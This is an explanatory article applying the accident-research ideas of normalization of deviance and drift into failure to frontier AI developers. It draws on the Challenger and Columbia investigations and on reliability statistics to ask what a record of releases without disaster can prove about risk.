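# Normalization of deviance and drift into failure at AI developers

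## What normalization of deviance and drift into failure mean

Normalization of deviance is the process by which people come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. Drift into failure is an organization's slow movement towards the limit of safe operation through many small steps, each of which looks reasonable to the people taking it. Both ideas come from the study of accidents in fields such as spaceflight and aviation. Some researchers now apply them to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These companies have released many models without a catastrophe, and some have relaxed safety rules they had set for themselves. This could be drift, or it could be calibrated learning, in which a developer tightens or loosens a standard because new evidence about the risk warrants it. The two can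 look the same from outside because both can produce a run of uneventful releases followed by a looser rule.

Most of the rules in dispute are in documents that the developers write themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model abilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do about them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. Readers can use it to check, up to a point, whether the developer did what it promised in its framework.

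### Vaughan's account of normalization

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she chose the case as an example of misconduct, believing that managers had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. More than a year into the work, she checked the three most controversial supposed violations against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules.

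She found a repeating cycle rather than misconduct. Engineers officially flag an anomaly, in this case damage to rubber seals in the booster rockets, as a possible danger. They analyse it and conclude that the risk is acceptable within a stated limit. When the next flight returns safely, that limit becomes the precedent for judging the next anomaly. Because each review starts from the last accepted limit, reviewers never have to approve the whole departure from the original design at once. The people involved see their decisions as conforming to the rules, and only outsiders or people who already know about the accident see deviance.

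Vaughan names three conditions that keep the cycle going. The first is the production of culture, in which repeated decisions build a shared belief that the risk is acceptable. Ambiguous signals reinforce that belief, as when a flight with damage is followed by one without, the damage seems to have a cause that will not recur, or damage happens so often that it looks like normal operation. The second is the culture of production, the wider setting in which engineers and managers alike regard compromises between cost, schedule and safety as ordinary professional work. The third is structural secrecy. Her later chapter on NASA's two shuttle accidents, *System Effects*, defines this as the way that organization structure and dependence on others for information obscure the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee it. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, as at NASA, where day-long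 arguments at the lowest level of review had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the time they reached the top.

This explanation contradicts the "amoral calculator" model. Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* describes that model as the view that business misconduct originates with individual decision-makers who weigh the likely costs of a violation against the gain. The two explanations call for different remedies. Punishing or replacing managers should help if they gamble knowingly, but if the organization produces the bad judgment, their replacements will repeat it. In 1996, seven years before NASA lost the shuttle Columbia, Vaughan expected this to happen there.

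Roger Boisjoly, the contractor engineer who argued hardest against the Challenger launch, disliked Vaughan's account. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. His objection was reasonable, because a theory based almost entirely on structure explains little about the person who sees the danger, speaks up and loses the argument. A second difficulty is that Vaughan describes the gradual acceptance of anomalies as part of all change. If so, finding it at a company is weak evidence of danger. Some anomalies are harmless, and the engineers who come to accept those are right.

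### Rasmussen, Snook, Dekker and Perrow

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, reached a similar picture from control engineering. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the workplace as a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload, and the point past which work stops being safe. People try out different ways of working within this space, moving about like molecules in a gas. Because managers try to cut costs and workers try to reduce effort, these variations become a steady migration towards the safety boundary.

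Redundant defences make the migration harder to see, because a breach in one of them has no visible effect. How close one worker is to causing an accident therefore depends on what people in other departments have done to the other defences, which that worker usually cannot know. Rasmussen concluded that the conditions for an accident of this kind are often already in place. If somebody had prevented the particular error that set it off, another error would very likely have done so later.

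Snook's *Friendly Fire* examines how two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in April 1994, killing all 26 people on board. Almost two years of investigation found no culprit. Snook attributed the shootdown to practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Groups adapt the rules to their own daily work, and for a long time this does no harm. *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, summarizes his model as saying that these local habits become dangerous when the situation is tightly coupled, meaning that each part depends closely on what the others are doing.

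Before his book *Drift into Failure* (2011), Sidney Dekker illustrated the idea with a single aircraft part in a paper, *Why we need new accident models*. In 2000 Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed off California after the screw assembly that moves its horizontal tail failed. The manufacturer had originally recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval grew to 700 hours by 1985, 1,000 by 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 a new schedule set it at eight months, which for this airline meant about 2,550 hours. Each extension was a modest step from the one before, and Dekker stresses that such steps broke no rule and that the regulator's representatives sat on the committees behind them. He argues that lopsided feedback drives drift. The saving from a longer interval is visible at once, but the lost safety is hard to measure, and every safe landing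 seems to confirm that the change was fine.

Two details in Dekker's account complicate the lesson. First, investigators found no evidence that anyone had adequately greased the recovered screw at the last scheduled interval, so neglect may explain part of what he attributes to drift. Second, the manufacturer changed its standard in response to evidence. After only a year of flights, it received reports of wear well beyond its predictions and recommended a regular check of the thread. Later the airline lengthened the interval between these checks too, and nobody required its mechanics to record the wear they measured, so the people who approved the extensions had no running record of their effect.

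Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It argues that in systems that are both highly complex and tightly coupled, small failures will sooner or later combine in ways that nobody foresaw, however good the management and even if standards never slip. Extra safety devices can make matters worse because they add complexity.

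For someone studying an AI developer, the differences between these theories are practical ones:

- On Vaughan's account there should be a paper trail, in which reviewers record an anomaly, accept it and then cite the acceptance the next time.
- Dekker's account leads one to expect the written standard itself to loosen, in steps too small for anyone to report as an incident.
- If Snook is right, the framework can stay the same word for word while the testing teams quietly stop doing what it describes. A comparison of published versions would then turn up nothing.
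- Rasmussen's model implies something about timing: the movement should quicken when competition or financial pressure increases.
- Perrow's theory allows for a disaster at a developer that never relaxed anything, so an accident would not by itself prove drift.

Outsiders can read successive frameworks but can seldom observe daily practice, so the public record is much more useful for detecting the kind of drift Dekker describes than the kind Snook describes.

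### Four mechanisms, applied to AI developers

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) believe their paper, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, is the first sustained application of this literature to frontier AI. They draw four mechanisms from Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, and argue that all four now operate at AI developers at once. Some of the parallels are stronger than others.

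Production pressure is the pull of schedules, competition and revenue against safety work. It typically reverses the burden of proof. Engineers at NASA once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 those who urged caution had to show that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues argue that the same reversal has happened in AI, under commercial rivalry between a handful of companies and strategic rivalry between the United States and China. The pressure is hard to dispute, but three of the four works they cite for the reversal date from 2018 or earlier, before today's chatbots existed. Those three can explain why a race would have this effect, but they can't provide evidence of how a present-day company decided on a release.

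The second mechanism is false assurance from prior success, which means treating the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. In AI, Barkett and colleagues find it in benchmark scores and deployment history. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm after release, the company concludes that both the model and the tests are sound. Each uneventful generation makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one, even though the next one is more capable. Of the four mechanisms, this one fits Vaughan's cycle most closely.

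As evidence of structural secrecy, they point out that safety teams, product teams and leadership have different incentives and information, and that the people who test a model for dangerous behaviour may lack the authority to change the outcome. They also cite the public departures of safety researchers who said that their companies put products first. These departures are poor evidence of structural secrecy, because a researcher who resigns over leaders' decision to put the product ahead of a warning is describing leaders who heard the warning. This looks more like production pressure, or even the amoral calculator, than like information lost on its way up a hierarchy.

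Barkett and colleagues think the fourth mechanism, erosion of independent oversight, is perhaps the most advanced in AI. They cite the 737 MAX as a precedent, where Boeing employees acting on behalf of the US aviation regulator did much of the safety analysis that the regulator nominally oversaw. AI developers likewise define, carry out and enforce the evaluations that are supposed to constrain them, and the expertise to judge frontier models builds up mainly inside the companies that make them. Oversight of AI does depend on the developers, but "erosion" is an odd word for this because it implies that there was independence to lose. Boeing's regulator had some, but Barkett and colleagues themselves call the governance of AI embryonic.

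The paper uses three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly. These cases show how the mechanisms work, but not how often they end in failure. According to the paper, the departures, the revised frameworks and the gap between test results and real-world safety all fit normalization, but they fit equally well with organizations learning under difficult conditions. It suggests checking whether revisions follow new safety information or competitors' moves as a partial test, but leaves this to others. It also acknowledges that the AI field is far more aware of such dangers than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage. It argues that awareness does not help while the structure stays the same, but says this is easier to assert than to verify.

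### The missing baseline

Deviance is a departure from a standard. NASA had mature procedures when it drifted, and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737. AI developers write their safety standards while they deploy the technology, with little operating experience to base them on. Barkett and colleagues observe that in such a field "industry practice becomes the baseline", so what would count as a violation in an older industry may be normal practice in AI.

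Khlaaf and West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that no public body has settled how much risk from AI a society should accept. They wrote the paper in April 2025 for the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry. For nuclear power, by contrast, Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk that people already accept in routine living. Engineers can check a design against such a limit. Without one, Khlaaf and West say, AI developers set their own tolerances and use the terms of safety engineering without its discipline, a practice they call "safety revisionism". They write as opponents of the industry and are mainly concerned with military use, but their argument about who sets the limit does not depend on either.

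Without an outside standard, drift can pass unnoticed, because a company can lower its practice without crossing any line that others have drawn. A relaxed rule is also weaker evidence of drift. A developer that wrote its first threshold with almost no evidence may have set it too strictly, so loosening it later could be a correction. Mechanics could measure wear on the thread of the Alaska Airlines screw in thousandths of an inch, but the properties that matter in an AI model are harder to measure, and it is often unclear whether a strange behaviour is an anomaly. The best substitute for an outside standard is the developer's own earlier framework. Comparing versions shows whether a commitment became weaker, but judging whether the earlier commitment was set at the right level requires evidence about the risk itself.

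## What the Challenger and Columbia investigations found

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. The Rogers Commission, appointed by President Reagan, traced in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* how NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had come to accept damage to such joints over the previous four years. NASA had written requirements for the joint, and inspectors measured the damage in thousandths of an inch, so readers can follow the departure from the standard almost flight by flight.

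### How O-ring damage became acceptable

Each booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, known as a field joint, and a similar pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. A layer of putty shielded the rings from the burning fuel. The secondary ring backed up the primary ring, and neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch either ring.

Tests cast doubt on the design well before the shuttle flew. In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water under pressure and found that the metal parts of the joint bent apart, although its engineers had calculated that they would close. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, judged the design unacceptable. In a January 1978 memo, they warned of "catastrophic failure", and the commissioners found no reply to it. In 1980 NASA nevertheless listed the joint as having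 a backup. In the same entry, NASA admitted that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40 percent of its maximum.

Inspectors first found O-ring erosion from a flight in November 1981, after the second shuttle mission. Gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the worst damage they ever found to a primary ring in a recovered field joint. Nobody raised it at the top-level readiness review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

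In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall conceded that the secondary ring was not a dependable backup. It reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, meaning that a single failure there could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. The joint now violated a NASA rule that such systems must be able to survive a failure. Headquarters waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the sixth mission. Two shuttle officials told investigators that NASA approved the waiver so that the mission could fly, but the official who signed it denied any connection. Several managers still believed that the joint had a backup in all but extreme cases.

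Erosion became common in 1984. After a flight that February damaged two rings, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. A ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed in a laboratory test, which left a margin of about 5 percent. On that basis, Marshall recorded that the damage was no constraint on future launches. Erosion had been a sign that the joint was not working as designed, but from then on it counted as a problem only if it exceeded the calculated limit. Headquarters asked for a formal review of the seals in April 1984 but did not receive the final answer until August 1985.

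In January 1985 a shuttle took off in the coldest launch up to then, with its O-rings at 53°F. Gas blew past a primary ring in a field joint and blackened the grease behind it, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made this more likely and that it might happen again on the next flight, but that the condition, though "not desirable", was "acceptable". The analysis filled 18 pages at an intermediate review but was cut to one chart for the top-level review, with no mention of temperature. The chart justified the risk partly by redundancy, which NASA had officially stopped relying on in 1982, and cited the previous year's review as its authority.

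When Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight, it found 0.171 inches of erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The primary ring had never sealed, and gas had begun to erode the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which requires engineers to resolve a problem, or show that it will not recur, before the next flight. He then waived it for six flights in a row. He reasoned that a leak test at too low a pressure had missed a bad seal, and that a higher-pressure test would catch the next one. The astronaut Sally Ride, who sat on the commission, objected that if the erosion limit was wrong for the nozzle joint, NASA should have suspected the limit for the field joint too.

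Raising the pressure of the leak test also made the O-ring erosion worse. Technicians pumped air between the rings, and at higher pressure the air blew holes in the putty, through which hot gas later reached the rubber. When they doubled the pressure for the nozzle joint to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage to that joint rose from 12 to 56 percent, and at 200 pounds it reached 88 percent. Thiokol and NASA knew about the effect but accepted it because at low pressure the putty could hide a ring that did not seal. Their decision therefore involved a trade-off between two dangers as well as complacency.

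In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although Thiokol was still looking for a fix. When a commissioner asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff marked the problem closed five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy called this a clerical error, but it kept the constraint from coming up as an open item in the last readiness review.

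### The teleconference on the eve of launch

On January 27 the forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which any shuttle had flown. According to testimony to the Rogers Commission, Mulloy replied that there was no launch rule for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing to invent one the night before a flight. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

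Thiokol's people then left the call to confer. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that they were not persuading anyone. A senior vice president told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. After half an hour, Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

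Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that the launch was unsafe, the opposite of the usual practice. Lund, a manager, gave the same account. For years he had defended Thiokol's readiness to fly to a sceptical Marshall, but that evening he found himself trying to prove that the motor would not work. He realized only days later that the roles had switched. Nobody had announced a new rule. The evidence was inconclusive, because Boisjoly had no data to quantify the danger and someone on the line pointed out that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F. The decision therefore depended on who had to prove what. Doubt about the seal, which would have stopped the launch under the old rule, was no longer enough.

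Others remembered the evening differently. Hardy thought the discussion was much like those before earlier flights, and the senior vice president said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. That judgment is harsher than Vaughan's, which puts more weight on what the participants had sincerely come to believe. The officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the objections, and the launch director testified that he would have stopped the countdown if he had known about them. The commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion.

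### The flights that managers left out

Before the Challenger launch, managers compared the temperatures of the flights on which field joints had suffered heat damage: 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These temperatures showed no clear pattern, but the comparison left out the flights without damage, which were nearly all warm. When the Rogers Commission included those flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the twenty at 66°F or above. It concluded that damage was almost certain below 65°F.

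These figures are correct for field joints, the kind that failed on Challenger, except that one of the twenty warm flights lost its boosters at sea, so nobody could inspect them. The pattern is much weaker if nozzle joints are also counted. The stronger leak test is another possible explanation, because all four cold flights came after Marshall introduced it for field joints. The table, calculated from the commission's flight list, covers both points. Its last column gives the probability that all four cold flights would be among the damaged ones if damage had occurred at random across flights.

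| Flights compared | Damaged at 63°F or below | Damaged at 66°F or above | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field joints, all inspected flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 1 in 253 |
| Field joints, only flights after the stronger leak test | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1 in 91 |
| Field and nozzle joints, all inspected flights | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | about 1 in 9 |

The leak test therefore does not explain the pattern in the field joints. The probabilities somewhat overstate the case, because the commissioners drew the line between cold and warm after seeing the data. Challenger's O-rings were also at 31°F, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, so the flight record could not show what would happen at that temperature. The best evidence about such cold came from laboratory tests. In 1985 Thiokol had compressed O-ring rubber between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as happens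 in the joint at ignition. At 100°F the rubber kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. Against this, Mulloy cited two tests at 30°F in which an O-ring had sealed in time, though not in an actual joint.

### Feynman's appendix

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. They ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose one shuttle. Earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed on 121 of nearly 2,900 flights, which did not support the managers' figure. Feynman thought a mature design might fail once in 50 flights, and that great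 care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100.

NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, or about 1 in 57. Two losses are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but they are consistent with the engineers' estimate and would be extremely unlikely if the managers' estimate were right.

Feynman's main argument was that the safe return of earlier flights with eroded O-rings did not show that erosion was safe. Officials had treated those flights as evidence of safety, arguing in part that the gas had burned through only a third of a ring's radius, which left a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a load the bridge was designed to carry, the design has failed, and the uncracked part is no safety margin. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. Since nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight,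 nobody could rule out damage three times as deep on the next one. He compared relying on past flights to playing Russian roulette, in which surviving one shot is little comfort for the next.

Past success is no guarantee of future success unless people completely understand the danger. If they know what causes an anomaly and what limits it, accepting it can be sound engineering. Thiokol had a model of erosion, but Feynman found that its engineers had fitted a curve to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value and others at half.

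Feynman also examined parts of the shuttle that had not failed. The main engines worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, yet the rules for certifying them had loosened in the same way. Originally, two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. After cracks appeared in turbine blades, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which it had found cracks, and eventually counted only a completely broken blade as a failure. By that definition no engine had ever failed, and the cracks were classed as a maintenance problem instead of a flight safety problem. Feynman acknowledged that this might be right, and a new blade design seemed to have stopped the cracking.

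By contrast, Feynman saw no decline in standards in the group that checked the flight software. This separate team tested each program as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error it found as serious even though no flight had been at risk. However, managers had begun to suggest cutting the tests because they had gone so well.

### Columbia and the fading of reforms

Feynman noted that nobody had made a similar study of the external fuel tank. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off that tank and hit Columbia's left wing just over a minute after launch. According to a NASA case study (2011), nobody saw it happen, and staff discovered the strike a day later in a routine review of launch photographs. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February, killing its crew of seven.

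The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam in its *Report Volume I* (2003). The foam problem paralleled the O-ring problem, starting with the written standard. The board pointed out that NASA's specifications required a design that shed no debris dangerous to the crew or vehicle. Foam came off anyway, and over a long history of strikes NASA came to tolerate it without enough engineering justification, which the board called a "pattern of acceptance". According to NASA (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter comparing the two accidents, so the board's agreement with her is not independent support for her theory.

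After Challenger, NASA spent 32 months redesigning and requalifying the booster joint, then flew 87 missions without losing a shuttle. It also moved control of the program to Washington and created a headquarters safety office. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that weak concern about anomalies, a silent safety program and schedule pressure "had returned" by the eve of the second accident. The program had lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade and handed some of its safety oversight to contractors. In 2001 a senior official told an inquiry that NASA had cut the shuttle's risk by more than a factor of five, and credited the workforce with the program's record of success.

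The Columbia board described good practices that had worn away, but also a reform that NASA had never completed. After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission had asked for a safety office with direct authority over the whole agency. The office that NASA created lacked this authority, and each space flight center kept its own safety staff, who reported to the center's director.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected the alertness that followed Columbia to fade too, so it recommended organizational changes. The next shuttle to fly, in 2005, shed a half-kilogram piece of foam, which missed the orbiter. The shuttle program manager, Wayne Hale, told a conference that NASA had wrongly believed it understood why foam came off. "We were lucky," he said (SpaceNews, 2005). Lax vigilance is a poor explanation for this, since NASA had just spent more than two years working on foam.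 NASA had a different weakness in the same period, according to a status report published by SpaceRef. It had committed to the board's recommendations without knowing how much it could achieve. When the work proved hard, it adjusted some mandatory standards to allow a "best effort", which made it look as though NASA had met them.

### Hindsight, selection and measurement

Hindsight makes it easy to pick out the memoranda that predicted the Challenger explosion. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, sums up the Rogers Commission's verdict as a failure to prevent "a predictable accident", but any accident may look predictable once investigators know which of many worries to follow up. The official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled that people in the program considered the boosters one of their least worrying parts. The flight with damage at 75°F was also real evidence against a link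 between cold and damage.

Even so, much of the case against NASA does not depend on hindsight. Boisjoly warned in writing in July 1985 that a joint failure could cost lives, and Mulloy imposed the launch constraint that same month. On the evening before the launch, the participants were already arguing about cold, so they did not need to know the outcome to compare all the cold flights with all the warm ones. The commission's confidence that a complete comparison would have settled the matter is harder to defend, because the data supported delaying the launch but could not have shown that the joint would fail.

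A more serious limitation is that researchers study Challenger and Columbia because they ended in disaster. Feynman's appendix helps a little, because he also examined the engines and the software to see whether the trouble extended beyond the boosters. He found loosened rules for engines that had caused no accident, and strict rules in a software group at the same agency. Drift can evidently go on for years without a loss, and it is not inevitable even under the same leadership. However, a few systems within one agency cannot show how often slipping standards end badly. That would take equally detailed records from organizations that relaxed their standards and came to no harm, which presidential commissions do not investigate.

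An O-ring is much easier to measure than the behaviour of an AI model, but measurement did not protect NASA. Precise erosion depths made a 5 percent margin look like sound engineering, although neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed. The measurements did make drift easier to establish afterwards, because the commissioners could show that the damage had passed the predicted limit and that NASA kept flying. When an AI developer decides to tolerate strange behaviour in a model, there may be no comparable number to show whether the problem is getting worse.

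## What a run of releases without disaster can prove

Feynman objected to counting safe shuttle flights as evidence because nobody understood what limited the damage to the seals. An AI developer that relaxes its precautions after many uneventful releases relies on a similar count. Its argument has four steps:

1. The developer released a series of models.
2. No catastrophe followed.
3. The next model is like those models in the respects that matter for safety.
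4. So the risk from the next release is lower than the developer used to think, and less caution will do.

Developers release the models they judge safe enough, so released models are not a random sample. They often release them in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, or with filters on what users can ask for. A record without disaster is therefore evidence about the models and precautions together, and a reason to keep that combination. To drop a precaution, a developer also needs evidence that it made no difference.

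A record of releases without disaster rules out only disasters large and quick enough to notice. It would miss harm that takes years to appear or that nobody traces to a model, and the newest models have had the least time to cause harm. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, a paper on self-driving vehicles, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) note that a safety analyst would usually like to count every failure that could have led to an accident, but may have to settle for serious accidents because only those are reliably logged. A run of releases without catastrophe can therefore include many near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not, and what the run shows depends on whether they count as successes or failures.

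The argument from past releases depends most on the next model being like the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that even a large sample of earlier products can give a wrong forecast, because the new product may not belong to the same population. They knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are, so they could not say, for instance, how much experience with automatic landing systems should count towards trust in a system that controls the whole flight. A more capable AI model differs from its predecessors in at least one important way, its new abilities, which capability thresholds are designed to detect.

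Even if all three premises hold, they show only that the risk is lower than the developer thought, and it could still be too high.

### The rule of three

Suppose every release has the same unknown probability *p* of causing a disaster, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of *n* clean releases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean run would have a 5% chance, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

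Under the rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. After 30 releases without a disaster, the bound is 3/30, or about 10% per release. A developer would need about 300 such releases to lower it to 1%.

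The 10% is an upper limit, not an estimate, and 30 clean releases are real evidence against a high risk. A clean run of 30 would have a 4% chance if each release carried a 10% risk, and a 74% chance if each carried a 1% risk. Someone who had thought these two risks equally likely should now favour the lower one by about 17 to 1. The same record is much less useful for choosing between a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk, because a clean run was likely in both cases (74% and 97%). For a catastrophe, that tenfold difference can matter a great deal.

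### Releases, users and hours of use

A developer could count conversations instead of 30 releases, which gives a much smaller bound per trial but many more trials with the next model. Suppose people have held 100 million conversations with its models without a disaster. The bound is then 3 in 100 million per conversation. If people hold another 100 million conversations with the next model, the bound on the expected number of disasters is three.

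Littlewood and Strigini obtain a similar result for software. If an observer starts with no view about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for some time without failing, they should give it a 50:50 chance of running that long again without a failure. The ratio of future use to past use therefore matters more than the unit used to measure it. When use is growing fast, counting releases can make the next model look safer than it is, because more people will use it than used any earlier one.

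The right unit for counting trials also depends on how the harm would happen. If the danger is misuse, each person with bad intentions is roughly a separate trial, so a large number of users is informative. A flaw in the model, however, is present in every copy, so running a million copies tests one design on many inputs. If the flaw appears only in circumstances that have not yet arisen, every copy will look safe until they do, and then all the copies may fail together.

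In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that the usual assumption that test results are independent can make assessments "extremely optimistic". This is because software with an unacceptable failure probability can still be very likely to pass a long series of tests. AI releases are not fully independent, since successive models from one developer share data, training methods and testers. Thirty releases may therefore provide less evidence than 30 independent trials, and a release that is only a minor update adds very little information.

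### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Engineers ran into these limits when they computerized flight controls. Civil aviation usually requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

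In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check such a requirement by testing. If a system fails once in a billion ten-hour missions, testers running one copy would wait more than 1.1 million years, on average, to see a failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

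Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which removing six bugs from a program cut its failure probability per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Progress slows because testers find the most frequently triggered faults first. Littlewood and Strigini mention a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence that it had not except another long run without failure. Retraining an AI model changes far more of the system than a typical repair does.

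Butler and Finelli make one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives one input a day in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from over a million years to about 16 months. Automated tests of AI models benefit from the same kind of speed-up, but the tests must resemble real use, and the tester must be able to recognize a wrong answer. Both are difficult when the worry is what a model might do in a situation nobody has thought of.

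Even with strong prior evidence of safety, a great deal of testing is still needed. According to Bishop and colleagues, a self-driving car would have to cover 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as the average American driver. An assessor who was already 90% confident that the car was about a hundred times safer than the average driver would still need 69 million miles. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that very high confidence has to come mainly from what engineers can justify before the test. Engineers who have tested a program for a thousand hours can believe that it will typically run for a million hours without failing only if they essentially believed it before testing.

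Bishop and colleagues report that Western aviation authorities accept evidence of good engineering practice instead of a statistical demonstration that software is safe enough. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plant designers therefore had to add separate protection where they needed greater reliability. The nuclear rule seems sounder, because it limits how much depends on a claim that nobody can check.

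The literature on safety-critical systems is relevant to AI developers, even though nobody asks them to meet the aviation standard. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), some uses of frontier AI meet the basic definition of safety-critical, because a failure could kill people or destroy property. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that nearly all the premises of traditional safety assurance fail for AI. If so, a record without disasters should prove less about an AI model than about a flight computer.

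### When the system changes

Several industries have rules for using an old record to support a new product. Under "proven in use" clauses in engineering standards, past operation can count as evidence of safety. American regulators can approve a medical device by a shorter route if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) argue in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that such rules don't specify how much the old record should count, so in practice assessors tend to reuse all of it or none.

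They and others try to calculate the right amount with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and then updates it on the evidence. Few assessors can defend a prior in that much detail. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only a statement or two that they can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000". The assessor then considers every prior that fits those statements and reports the worst result.

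Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, applied the method to a new system that engineers believe to be no worse than the old one. If they know that the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and are 90% sure that the replacement is no worse, the replacement's expected failure probability could still be about 10% by the paper's formula. This worst case is extreme, since it assumes that a worse replacement fails every time, but it shows that a modest doubt about whether the replacement is as good can outweigh the old system's very good record.

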